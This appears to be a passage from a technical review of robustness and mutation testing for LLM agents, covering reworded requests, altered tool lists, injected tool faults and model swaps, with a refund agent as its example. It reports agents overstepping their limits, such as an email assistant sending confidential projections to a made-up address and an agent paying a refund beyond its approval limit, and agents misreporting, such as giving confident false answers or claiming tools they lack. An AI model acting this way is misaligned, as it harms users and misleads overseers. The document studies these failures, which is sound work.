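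Feng and colleagues tested agents with 80 tool functions in finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. They measured the share of cells in which at least one of five attempts caused an error. Their guided search scored between 46% and 85% across three models and the five fields. A simpler method, in which the rewriting model only reflected on its own failed attempts, scored between 40% and 78%. The guided search was better in every comparison, by 0.7 to 19.5 percentage points.

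These are not failure rates for ordinary requests. If every rewrite were equally likely to fail, an error in 63% of cells within five attempts would imply that about 18% of rewrites fail, since 1 − 0.82⁵ ≈ 0.63. The method also picks the rewrites most likely to cause errors. And because the results compare two ways of searching, they don't show how often the agents failed on the plain requests, so rewording may not have caused some of the errors.

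Preserving the user's intent in the rewrites is a harder problem. The rewriting model's instructions allow any request that a human could understand "after careful reasoning", which is a loose standard. One stored trick replaces a clear choice of travel class with vague words that suggest more comfort. Another suggests that an account number might be an old one. In the kettle case, the customer might write "It's order 4417, unless that was my previous one". A sensible agent would ask which order the customer meant, so the test penalises good behaviour if the tester still expects the agent to go ahead with 4417.

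Feng and colleagues also checked that the rewrites read naturally, using perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. The rewrites scored close to the plain requests and far from typical attacks. But a rewrite can read naturally and still change the meaning of the request, and the check on intent depends on another model's judgement. A person who knows the task should therefore read at least the rewrites that caused errors.

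Some of the errors are serious under any reading. Feng and colleagues asked a commercial email assistant to reply to Sarah, who had requested the company's financial projections, and tell her that the projections were confidential. Instead of replying, the assistant wrote a new email and sent the projections to an address it had made up. The request was ordinary, and Sarah's address was in the inbox.

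Coding benchmarks often do the opposite and tidy up untidy requests. Gloaguen and colleagues found that many of the original task descriptions in their projects were too vague to test, and some were only a few words long. They had a model rewrite each one as a standard description, with sections for the expected behaviour, the observed behaviour and a specification. This makes the scoring fairer, because an agent can't meet a requirement that nobody stated. It also adds information that a real user may leave out, so success on the rewritten version doesn't show how the agent would handle a vague request such as "login broken again".

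## Removing, reordering and misdescribing tools

The instruction "Check the policy before promising a refund" works only if the model picks the right tool. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model chooses using only each tool's name, description and schema (the structured list of inputs). The schema for "issue refund" might contain an order number and an amount, each with its own short description. The model also receives the tools as a list, so each one has a position.

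A tester can change a tool's name, description, schema text or position separately, because none of them affects what the tool does when the control logic runs it. If the agent then behaves differently, the cause is how the tool was presented to the model.

Bhardwaj's three tool operators are removal, reordering and noise. The noise operator can alter a tool's schema as well as its description. Two more operators are worth adding:

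- **Renaming** changes a tool's name and nothing else. "Issue refund" might become "send repayment".
- **Addition** puts in a tool that resembles a needed one but does a different job, such as "issue store credit" beside "issue refund".

Both imitate routine events. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools that other organisations may run. A supplier can rename a tool or add ten new ones without asking the shop.

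A good agent should behave the same after either change, but the tester has to keep the rest of the setup consistent. If the prompt still mentions "issue refund" after the tool is renamed, the agent may try to call a tool that no longer exists, which is a realistic fault worth finding. But if the evaluator searches the trace for the old name, the test itself is faulty, because it will fail runs in which the customer received the refund.

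### Three cases of removal

The effect of removing a tool depends on whether the task needs it and whether anything else can replace it. In the table, the shop has also given its agent a tool that searches the help pages, which contain the refund terms.

| Case | Tool removed | Good response | What other responses show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed, with no substitute | "Issue refund", for the cracked kettle | The agent hands over the case or says it can't pay | A false confirmation is a silent failure, and a back-door payment is a forbidden action |
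| Needed, with a substitute | "Check policy" | The agent finds the 30-day rule in the help pages and pays the refund | A handover is an unnecessary loss, and a refund without any check breaks a rule |
| Never used | "Pass to a human", for the 60-dollar kettle | Nothing changes | A worse result means the agent is sensitive to the list itself, and a better one suggests that the tool was a distraction |

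Whether the agent needs a tool depends on the task. It doesn't need "pass to a human" for the kettle, but it does for a 500-dollar claim. Removing the tool from the second task is a severe test, because a graceful agent would normally use it to hand over the claim. Without it, the agent should tell the customer that a human has to approve the refund and that it can't reach one. If it pays the 500 dollars instead, it was obeying the limit only when it could pass the claim to a human.

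Removing a tool also moves every later tool up one place. If the agent changes its behaviour after losing a tool it never used, the tester can put an irrelevant tool, such as a weather forecast, in the same position and rerun the test. If the old behaviour returns, the change was probably caused by the later tools' positions or the length of the list.

### How models respond to missing tools

In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) present FAIL-TaLMs, a benchmark with 906 working tools and 575 tasks that models can solve with the full list. For each task, they removed a necessary tool and kept the others. A person could easily do the missing tool's work in 261 tasks, such as telling a joke, but not in the other 314, such as simulating a rocket launch.

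They also asked each model, "Do you have the right tools to complete the task?" The model could answer yes, no or "I don't know", and they counted the last two as recognising the gap. The table covers the 314 harder tasks, except for its second column, which gives the pass rate on all 575 tasks with every tool present. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Passed with all tools | Passed without the tool | Recognised the gap | Answered yes, then failed |
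|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 9% | 85% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 11% | 9% | 82% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 54% | 6% | 5% | 90% |

Claude and GPT-4o passed equally often with all their tools, and their pass rates fell to almost the same low level without the one they needed. Pass rates alone would therefore not distinguish them, although GPT-4o wrongly claimed to have the tools for most of the tasks it failed. Claude said it had the tools it needed on 94% of the tasks with a full list, so it wasn't simply answering "no" every time.

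Even Claude's 85% is weaker than it looks, because most of it consists of "I don't know" answers. Claude answered a firm "no" on only 9% of the harder tasks. The measure also depends on asking the model directly, and a model that admits to a gap when asked may not mention it in its closing message.

The pass rates need some caution too, because GPT-4o was also the judge. With no tools, GPT-4o still passed 29% of the tasks and Claude 10%. GPT-4o may have answered more tasks correctly from its training data, or the judge may have accepted plausible but made-up answers.

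Treviño and colleagues then let the models ask a person for help. This did not make them more successful when a tool was missing, even where the person could easily have done the tool's work. So an agent with a "pass to a human" tool may not use it well when another tool disappears.

### Adding similar tools

If extra tools distract a model, removing some should help. *AgentWeave* (2026) proposes a design based on this idea. The application first removes tools that the user's role or the company's policy rules out. A router then cuts the list to tools relevant to the task, and the model chooses from those.

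The opposite experiment, adding tools, provides evidence that long lists do harm. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, took 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of whether models call tools correctly. They had one model write related requests and another write a tool for each request. After discarding tools that duplicated the original, they added about three per task, which raised the average list from 2.7 tools to 5.6.

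With a longer list of tools, accuracy fell for all nine models, by between 1% and 8%. On 200 tasks, that is between 2 and 15 more failures, so the smallest losses could easily be chance. The models sometimes picked the wrong tool, and sometimes picked the right one but filled in its inputs wrongly. In a few cases, the longer list led a model to solve a task it had failed before.

An added tool also has to be wrong for the task, which is hard to ensure. One request was for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League. With the longer tool list, an agent called a tool that returns the whole league table instead of the one that returns a single team's rank. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor count this as an error, but the table contains the answer, so an evaluator that checked the final reply would probably accept it.

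For the customer-service agent, an "issue store credit" tool is a better addition than a second order-lookup tool, because giving credit to a customer who asked for money back is wrong whatever steps the agent took.

### Position in the list

Faghih and colleagues gave models BFCL requests with two tools that were identical except for the final digit of their names. GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%. It used at least one correctly in 81.0%, so it used both in 12.8% and only the later one in 0.8%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the later one. The digits 1 and 2 in the names may explain some of the preference for the first tool. Calling both tools could matter more than the preference, because a shop that accidentally listed "issue refund" twice might refund a customer twice.

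Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, separated a preference for a position from a preference for a particular tool. They collected ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Each request ran five times, with the list rotated so that every tool came first once. They then calculated

bias = ½ × Σ |Pᵢ − 1/5|

once with Pᵢ as the share of choices that went to tool i, and once with Pᵢ as the share that went to position i. The bias is 0 if the choices are spread evenly and 0.8 if they all go to one place. A model that always picks the same weather service scores 0.8 for tools and 0 for position, and a model that always picks the top of the list scores the reverse.

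Across seven models, position bias ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3 235B to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. At 0.50, a single position could have received up to 70% of the choices instead of 20%. Tool bias ranged from 0.25 to 0.37.

Blankenstein and colleagues average the two scores, and most models score between 0.3 and 0.4. They interpret the average as the share of choices that would have to change to make the selection fair. The average understates the problem, because a model that always picked the first tool would score only 0.4.

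These experiments used equally good tools, so the models had little besides position to guide their choice. Position bias was strongest in the groups where no tool was a clear favourite. An agent with four distinct tools will probably react much less to reordering. Bhardwaj's rule that tool order should not matter covers only tasks with a clear solution and applies to final results, so switching between two equivalent weather services would not break it. For the customer-service agent, reordering is a more useful test once the tester has added "issue store credit". Moving the new tool above and below "issue refund" shows whether the agent picks by position when two tools look alike.

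### Names and descriptions

Faghih and colleagues also edited the description of one of the two identical tools and ran each request with the tools in both orders. The table gives the number of correct uses of the edited tool for each correct use of the original.

| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A claim to be the most effective tool, to be called "whenever possible" | 7.5 | 7.8 |
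| A claim that someone actively maintains the tool | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| "Developed by Google" | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| An example of how to use the tool | 1.1 | 1.6 |

None of these edits changed what the tool did, and the models' overall success barely changed. With the strongest claim, GPT-4.1 used at least one of the tools correctly in 78.9% of cases, compared with 81.0% when the descriptions were identical. A test suite that checks only whether the task succeeded would miss a change in which tool the models used, even if one tool cost ten times as much as the other.

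The same edit makes a good noise mutant. If the description of "issue refund" tells the agent to call it whenever possible, a good agent will still look up the order, verify identity and check the policy first. Faghih and colleagues measured only how agents choose between equivalent tools, so their ratios don't predict how often an agent would skip those steps.

To find out which part of a tool's text affects models' choices, Blankenstein and colleagues replaced names with random strings, shuffled names among the tools in a group, scrambled only the descriptions or only the text about inputs, and swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools. Changing the descriptions reliably shifted the models' choices. The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its text matched the user's request, though no factor fully explained the choices. Training a small model further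 on text about one provider's tool strengthened its preference for that tool, so renaming a well-known tool may remove an advantage that came from training.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor object that tests with meaningless names and descriptions provide limited evidence about real use, because developers usually control the text and can make it accurate. This objection is fair for random strings but weaker for tools from outside suppliers. Testers can address this objection by using names that a supplier might choose.

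### AgentRobustBench

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of these changes. It applies 22 kinds of change, most of them modelled on bug reports from real software projects, to 199 single-turn tasks from five existing benchmarks. It tests OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 other models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Fixed rules, rather than a model acting as judge, compare each tool call with the correct one.

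The benchmark borrows its four groups from a mathematical model of decision-making with incomplete information, called a partially observable Markov decision process:

- **Observation** changes affect the text the model reads: typos or rewording in the request, and rewording in the descriptions of tools and their inputs.
- **Action** changes affect the options. They add tools with related functions, or a second tool with the same name as the correct one and missing or wrong details.
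- **Reward** changes affect the information for choosing between similar tools, such as their cost and speed.
- **Transition** changes make the first tool call return an error, such as a timeout.

On average, accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points with observation changes, 10 to 20 for most models with action changes, about 40 with reward changes and about 30 with transition changes. The losses varied widely within these groups. The table gives the losses in percentage points for everything except the transition errors, with gains shown as negative numbers.

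| Change | Loss for o4-mini | Range over 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| Typos in the request | 9.0 | 3.0 to 13.1 |
| Reworded request | 8.5 | −1.0 to 8.5 |
| Reworded tool descriptions | −1.0 | −1.5 to 4.5 |
| Reworded input descriptions | 3.0 | −1.5 to 5.0 |
| Related tools added | 12.1 | 3.5 to 12.6 |
| Second tool with the same name (five kinds) | 14.9 to 19.0 | −6.2 to 29.3 |
| Misleading cost or speed cues (four kinds) | 10.1 to 16.0 | 10.1 to 53.0 |
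| The same cues with an abbreviated tool name (two kinds) | 59.7 to 60.4 | 40.6 to 68.9 |

Rewording tool descriptions had a near-zero effect in Zhou and colleagues' tests, where the descriptions kept their meaning and the tools mostly did different jobs. This is compatible with the results of Faghih and colleagues, who added a boast to the description of one of two identical tools. An honest rewording is therefore fairly safe when only one tool fits the task, but a small addition can decide the choice between two that fit equally well.

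Abbreviated names appear to lower scores by far the most, but much of that drop may come from the scoring. In one example, a user asks for the capital of Brazil and the model correctly calls `country_info.capital`. The change adds a tool called `cou_info.cap` and makes it the only correct answer. A model that makes the same call as before now scores zero, even though the original tool is still available and nothing in the request favours the new one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to "name bias", meaning that the model goes by the name and ignores the description, but the user would have no reason to complain about the original call.

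Without the two abbreviated kinds, o4-mini's average loss from reward changes drops from 33 points to 13. The average loss across all 21 models drops only from 41 to 31, so the remaining four kinds still cause large losses.

Those four kinds provide better evidence that names matter. The request is for the cheapest or quickest option, and a rival tool has a name that suggests it is cheap or fast but a description that lists a higher cost or a longer time. For the customer-service agent, this would be a tool called "issue refund fast" that takes ten days. In the tests about cost, the models' average accuracy was 32% when the rival's name ended in a misleading word and 41% when it ended in a neutral "1". The comparison may be flawed, because the published example of the misleading version also has a neutral ending. One model, o4-mini, did slightly better with the misleading names.

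Another problem is that the baseline includes 51 tasks from the ToolEyes benchmark that Zhou and colleagues left out of the reward changes and the same-name changes, because those tasks lack a single correct tool with suitable rivals. Part of each loss could therefore come from comparing different sets of tasks, as could part of the apparent gains of a few models when a second tool shared the correct one's name. Comparing accuracy before and after each change on the same tasks would solve this.

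The test with related tools seems to have used all 199 tasks, judging by the benchmark's totals, so its result is easier to trust. Every model lost accuracy, by 8.5 points on average. This is consistent with the losses that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found and is good evidence for removing near-duplicate tools from an agent's list.

Larger models were not consistently more robust. In the LoopTool family, reward changes lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 43 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 51. Training on mutated tasks helped more. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with changed text, extra tools and misleading cues, and it lost 33 points from reward changes, while a version trained on unchanged tasks lost 45. Both were about equally accurate on the unchanged tasks.

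None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, which are much more capable than GPT-4.1 or o4-mini. The effect sizes may be out of date, so a team should measure them again on its own model before relying on them.

### Descriptions that are already wrong

The original description of a tool is often incorrect, although noise operators are meant to start from a correct one. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding errors in tool documentation. The method generates many natural requests and looks for ones that make the tool crash or lead the agent to a wrong answer.

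Both could happen to the customer-service agent. Suppose the schema for "look up order" requires an order number but omits the rule that it must start with "ORD-". The agent enters 4417, and the tool crashes. Now suppose the schema for "issue refund" requires an amount but doesn't specify that it must be in cents. The agent enters 60, the tool reports success, and the customer gets 60 cents. The second error is worse because the tool's reply may show no sign of it.

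Milev and colleagues used ToolFuzz to test 32 common tools from LangChain, a popular library for building agents, and 35 tools of their own. They found that many public tools have descriptions that leave out necessary information. ToolFuzz identified 20 times as many failing requests as two simpler methods based on prompting a model. That figure counts requests rather than faulty tools, so one unit missing from a description could account for hundreds of failures.

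The bug reports that Zhou and colleagues collected contain similar cases:

- A tool for searching computer logs gave "1h ago" as the default for one input. Agents copied the phrase, and the program rejected it.
- A flight search in τ-bench had a description that promised direct flights, while the program returned flights with one stop.
- A misleading description of a filter led a tool to return every record instead of the selected ones, without an error.
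- Nine related database tools had such vague descriptions that models kept choosing the wrong one. The developers fixed this by adding a note to each about when not to use it.

A faulty description distorts mutation testing in both directions. If the original agent already fails most refund tasks because of the missing unit, further noise can do little damage, so the agent will look robust. A supposedly harmless rewording might also add "in cents" and make the mutant better than the original. The tester should therefore check each description against the program before making any mutants, just as testers of ordinary software usually first confirm that the original gives the right output. For "issue refund", this means making a few test payments and checking the amounts in the shop's records.

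## Tools that fail or return bad data

A tool can have an accurate description and still fail when the agent calls it. The shop's database might be down, or it might return an old copy of an order. Such a runtime fault changes only the tool's result, which is part of the context, so the agent finds out partway through the job, if at all. Removing a tool instead changes the agent's configuration, and the tool is visibly missing from the tool list. The table shows what can happen when the agent calls "look up order".

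| Condition | What the model receives | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Tool absent | A tool list without "look up order" | Tell the customer that it can't look up orders, and hand over the case |
| Timeout | A notice that no reply came within 30 seconds | Try again a few times, then hand over |
| Error | "Service unavailable" or "permission denied" | Retry if the service is unavailable, but hand over if the database refuses access |
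| Partial data | The order record without its delivery date | Notice the gap and look for the date elsewhere |
| Plausible false data | A complete record with the wrong delivery date | Check the date if anything contradicts it |

Gupta classifies faults by whether a retry can succeed. For example, a retry can work once a temporary limit on the number of requests has passed, but it won't fix a suspended account. Retrying is also risky with tools that change something. If "issue refund" times out, the payment may already have gone through, and a second call could refund the customer twice. A good agent would check the shop's records before retrying.

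### One wrong delivery date

Suppose "look up order" returns the right record for the cracked kettle but gives the delivery date as 39 days ago instead of nine. The agent asks for the email address, and the customer's answer matches the record. It then calls "check policy", which returns the 30-day rule. The agent issues no refund and tells the customer that the refund period ended nine days ago.

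Every step after the lookup is correct for the record the agent received. The agent followed all five of its instructions, and its closing message accurately describes what it did. The trace contains no error code, failed call or empty field, so it looks like the trace of a proper refusal. This is why plausible false data is the hardest of these faults to handle. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, calls this a silent error, meaning a result that is wrong in a way that matters to the task but is plausible, fits the tool's schema and shows no sign of failure.

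The agent can catch the error only if something contradicts the date. If the customer said the kettle arrived last week, a good agent would look up the order again or pass the case to a human. If nobody mentioned a date, no agent could detect the error, and the tester shouldn't count the refusal as a weakness.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), which tests data-analysis agents, reports that retrying works well when a tool returns false data once. When the tool keeps returning false data, the agents continue to adopt wrong answers even after checking.

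### How often agents notice

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks and made one tool call go wrong in each faulty trial. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. If they raise that many alarms whatever happens, the share of false values they really noticed is

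(0.588 − 0.268) ÷ (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44

compared with 0.88 for explicit errors. Two of the models also ran with an extra instruction to check each tool result, which didn't improve detection.

False values had no clear effect on the share of runs that ended in the same state as a fault-free run. But this measure covers only the state of the simulated environment, such as its files and bookings, so it doesn't detect when an agent repeats a false number to the user.

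Partial data can also mislead agents. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750. Partial results led to a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs. The true effect is probably larger, because this fault left the result unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired. When the system denied permission, the agents gave a confident wrong answer in 15.3% of runs and reported failure or gave no result in 78.1%.

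Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, which is a second model backed by ordinary code. It reduced confident wrong answers across all faults from 17.3% to 10.8%. One of its checks rejects an answer if none of the answer's main figures appears in any tool result. That check would miss the wrong delivery date, because the tool did return that date.

### Injecting faults between the agent and the tool

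Testers usually create these faults with a layer of code between the agent and its tools. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) wraps the code that runs each tool and leaves the agent's prompt, memory and control loop untouched. When the model requests a call, the layer can raise an error, delay the reply, never reply, or run the real tool and alter the result. To create the wrong delivery date, the layer would run the real lookup, change 9 days to 39 and pass on the edited record. If it also logs the original reply, the evaluator has the true date, which is missing from the agent's trace.

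The layer at which faults are injected affects whether they reach the agent. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, code around each tool retried failed calls, so few faults reached the agent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects faults at the MCP interface, a step that Iannillo had left to future work. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, reports that real faults can arise at any point between the agent and the tool, including in the wrapper code that connects them.

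Iannillo gave three OpenAI models five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill. Each combination of model, task and fault ran three times, for 225 runs, 45 per fault.

| Fault | Correct | Wrong answer with no warning | Timeout or error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool unreachable | 31 | 9 | 5 |
| Slow reply | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| No reply | 15 | 2 | 28 |
| Garbled result | 37 | 7 | 1 |
| Slightly wrong result | 20 | 24 | 1 |

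Garbled results did much less harm than slightly wrong ones, apparently because the models stopped relying on the tool and worked out the answer without it. Iannillo concludes that all three models were equally vulnerable to slightly wrong results, but the counts don't support this. o3 gave an unflagged wrong answer in 4 of 15 runs, compared with 9 for GPT-4 and 11 for its smaller version.

The tasks were also too easy to show much about recovery. In every successful run where the tool would never have replied, the model had not called it. A model can divide a restaurant bill without a calculator, but it needs the shop's records to work out a delivery date. The faults also lasted for the whole run, so retrying could never help.

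### AgentNoiseBench

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on a wider range of faults, based on logs of real conversations between users and agents. It includes five kinds of tool noise and five kinds of user noise. User noise changes the customer's side of the conversation, for example by making a request vague or contradictory.

They added the noise to tasks from τ²-bench (a successor to τ-bench), VitaBench (which covers deliveries, shops and travel) and two question-answering datasets. A model generated the noise, using a prompt tuned to hurt o3's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, so ordinary faults may do less harm. The table shows the published success rates averaged over all models and settings.

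| Tasks | No noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 64% | 42% | 56% |
| VitaBench | 41% | 32% | 33% |
| Question answering | 36% | 29% | Not tested |

Tool noise changed which model scored highest. On τ²-bench, Qwen3-Max in its thinking mode fell from 87% to 56%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 61%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. They suggest that a model can often infer what a confused user means, but can't infer facts that only the tool can provide. The τ²-bench results fit this explanation well, but on VitaBench the two kinds of noise reduced performance almost equally.

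The next table gives the average success rate for each kind of noise in the retail tasks, which most resemble the customer-service agent's work. Without noise, the average was 72%.

| Tool noise | Success | User noise | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service failure | 32% | Vague request | 54% |
| Incomplete result | 39% | Contradictory request | 58% |
| False data | 48% | Change of topic | 62% |
| Misleading remark | 52% | Redundant information | 64% |
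| Redundant information | 65% | Testing the agent's limits | 66% |

Service failures reduce task success more than false data does, although false data is harder to notice. These results are compatible because an agent that reports a broken service still fails the task.

The separate airline results are unreliable. The scores for vague requests and for misleading tool remarks are identical for 15 of the 16 model settings and differ by 0.1 points for the other. Two separate experiments would almost never match this closely, so one column is probably a copy of the other.

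Some tasks probably also became unsolvable. In one published example, a passenger asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. The true record is for an economy ticket with one bag, but the tool returns a first-class ticket with three. Unless the agent can get the right record from a second lookup or another source, "three" is the reasonable answer.

### ToolRobustBench

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) used simpler tasks to find out which stage of a tool call goes wrong. Each task needs one call to one of 16 simulated tools, such as a route planner, and fixed rules check the answer. The benchmark has 14 kinds of change, grouped into four families, and applies each kind at light, medium and heavy severity. Seven models each attempted 48 tasks under every condition, including the unchanged versions, which gave 15,456 records, 14,112 of them with a change.

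| Family | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original task | 97.9% |
| Tool interface | An obscure tool name | 91.8% |
| User's request | A distracting second goal | 77.3% |
| Runtime | A timeout after part of the reply | 68.8% |
| Tool output | A missing field or a competing result | 45.5% |

Changes to the tool's output lowered every model's score the most, and no model reached 60% on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average across the four families, at 76.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest, at 66.4%.

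Missing evidence was the hardest kind of change, with a success rate of 14.2%. Zheng and colleagues asked a person to judge whether the original answer was still recoverable in 60 of these cases. It was at least partly recoverable in all the light cases, 70% of the medium ones and 35% of the heavy ones. Many of the heavy cases therefore had no solution, but the scoring still required the original answer, so an agent that correctly reported the missing data would have failed. The light cases are better evidence of a real weakness, because only 48% of them were solved by at least one of the seven models, even though the answers were at least partly recoverable.

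In ToolRobustBench, success fell to 46% when tool output had renamed fields or a different structure, but Rabanser and colleagues found that similar changes had little effect. Strict scoring may explain part of the difference, because models in ToolRobustBench had to reproduce an exact expected result.

### When two faults occur together

Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of changes and found that agents succeeded less often, on average, with both changes than with the more damaging one alone. At medium severity, the average success rate was 62.1% with the more damaging change alone and 44.8% with both. At heavy severity, the rates were 29.2% and 20.0%.

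Part of this is arithmetic. If two faults act independently, the agent has to overcome both, so their success rates multiply. The published averages imply a success rate of about 88.7% with the milder change alone at medium severity, which gives

0.621 × 0.887 ≈ 0.55

The observed rate was about 10 points lower, which suggests that the changes made each other's effects worse. At heavy severity, the same calculation gives 0.21, almost exactly the observed rate. These estimates are rough because they multiply averages over five different pairs.

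The strongest interactions combined competing results with either similar tools or a contradictory request. For example, a customer might first give the order number as 4417 and later as 4471, while the lookup returns both records. The agent could resolve either fault alone, by picking the record that matches the customer's only number or by using the only record returned to tell which number was right. With both faults, the agent has to ask the customer.

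Two of the ten combinations of pair and severity, however, scored 8 and 11 points higher than the more damaging change alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that explicit error messages may have made some of the combined cases easier to recognise. They also left out pairs on which almost every run failed, so other pairs can do more damage than these averages show. A team that expects two faults to occur together, such as vague requests during a partial outage, therefore has to test that combination directly.

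### Training agents with faulty tools

Developers can also use injected faults in training. *PALADIN* (2025) adds tool failures to recorded runs and has GPT-5 write the recovery steps for an agent to learn from. According to Kraishan, this raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. But the method inserts a recovery where an error signal appears, and a wrong delivery date produces none.

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the behaviour in its successful attempts more likely. Training starts without noise. Whenever the success rates with and without noise come within 5 percentage points, the system adds noise to more of the attempts, up to half, and makes the noise harder to handle. It compares noisy attempts only with other noisy attempts, so that an attempt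 doesn't count as poor just because its conditions were harder.

They trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters and tested them on τ²-bench and VitaBench tasks, with and without noise from AgentNoiseBench. The table gives success rates averaged over six domains. "Clean training" uses the same reinforcement-learning method, GSPO, without noise.

| Model | Training | Test without noise | Test with noise |
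|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| 8B | Clean | 28.6% | 22.1% |
| 8B | Noisy | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| 32B | None | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| 32B | Clean | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| 32B | Noisy | 37.7% | 32.1% |

Noisy training added about 4 to 5 points in the noisy tests and 1 to 2 points in the clean ones. It also made the drop in scores from noise about a third smaller. But when Chen and colleagues put noise into every training attempt, the smaller model succeeded on only 13.3% of noisy delivery tasks, compared with 16.0% after clean training and 21.5% with the gradual method.

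In one retail example, a customer confirmed the return of a keyboard and a mouse after several tool errors. The untrained model started recommending desk lamps and never processed the return, while the trained model returned both items. In 78% of the 23 noisy retail tasks that only the trained model solved, the untrained model had likewise collected the necessary information but failed to take the final action.

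These results don't show whether the gains carry over to faults that were absent from training. The training noise included failed, incomplete, redundant and misleading (including false) tool results, so every kind of tool noise in the test had a counterpart in training. Among the kinds of user noise, only changes of topic had no clear counterpart, and the published results don't include a separate score for them. The training and test tasks also came from the same domains. This overlap can't explain the advantage over clean training, which used the same tasks, but familiarity with the kinds of noise could.

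A better test would leave one kind of fault out of training and measure performance on that fault alone. For the customer-service agent, the developer could train on timeouts, errors and incomplete records, then test on wrong delivery dates. If the agent had learned only to react to error messages and missing fields, it would do no better on the wrong dates than an agent trained without any faults.

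## Swapping or downgrading the model

Replacing the model changes how the agent interprets every message, including its own instructions, whereas a faulty tool changes one message that the model reads. Bhardwaj has two model operators. A swap replaces the model with one of about the same ability, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of GPT-4o, and a downgrade replaces it with an older or weaker one, such as GPT-4o mini.

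Swapping the model should reveal whether the agent depends on one model's default behavior. The customer-service prompt requires an identity check before any refund but doesn't specify how to do it. With the original model, the agent happens to ask for the email address on the order. With another model, it might accept the customer's name, which anyone could read on the parcel. Both checks follow the prompt, so the swap would expose a missing instruction that the original model's behavior had hidden.

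Downgrading the model should test how well the rest of the agent compensates for a weaker one. Suppose the weaker model sometimes forgets the 200-dollar limit. If only the prompt contains the limit, the shop will pay out large refunds without approval. If the refund tool also rejects amounts over the limit, the mistake does no harm. A good agent may complete fewer tasks after a downgrade, but it shouldn't break more rules.

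A small drop in compliance after a model swap can mean a large relative increase in rule violations. In a test of compliance under pressure in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), Gemma complied in 97.1% of cases and GLM in 93.8%. Swapping Gemma for GLM would therefore more than double the violation rate, from 2.9% to 6.2%.

### Why this is the bluntest operator

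When a tester deletes one rule, any change in behaviour probably comes from that rule. Swapping the model may change several things at once, including how the agent reads the rules, which tools it prefers, what facts it knows and which settings it accepts. If the agent starts paying refunds too early after a swap, the tester knows that the model matters but not which difference is responsible.

"Similar ability" also has no agreed meaning. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) treated three models as comparable because they were close together on a coding leaderboard. They acknowledge that this definition is informal and that leaderboard positions depend partly on the software around each model. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard setup. Claude Opus 4.5,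 one of the six, scored 45.9% in that setup but 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding program. Whether another model counts as its equal therefore depends on the tester's setup.

Developers also tune their prompts to the model they have. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimised a prompt for each of 11 models and tried it on the others. On average, a model's accuracy was 1.4 points lower with a prompt optimised for another model than with its own ordinary prompt. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts to the minimum each model needed. The prompt shortened for one Gemma model worked on all five other models, while the one shortened for a Qwen model worked on none.

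Some agent prompts transfer better between models. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) optimised prompts for agents running on Qwen3-8B, and in most tests these prompts also helped agents running on Gemma-4 and gpt-oss-20b. The paper attributes this to the prompts describing the structure of the task rather than exploiting one model's quirks.

Control code can also depend on a model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Several agents broke when OpenAI removed one input setting from its o3 and o4-mini models.

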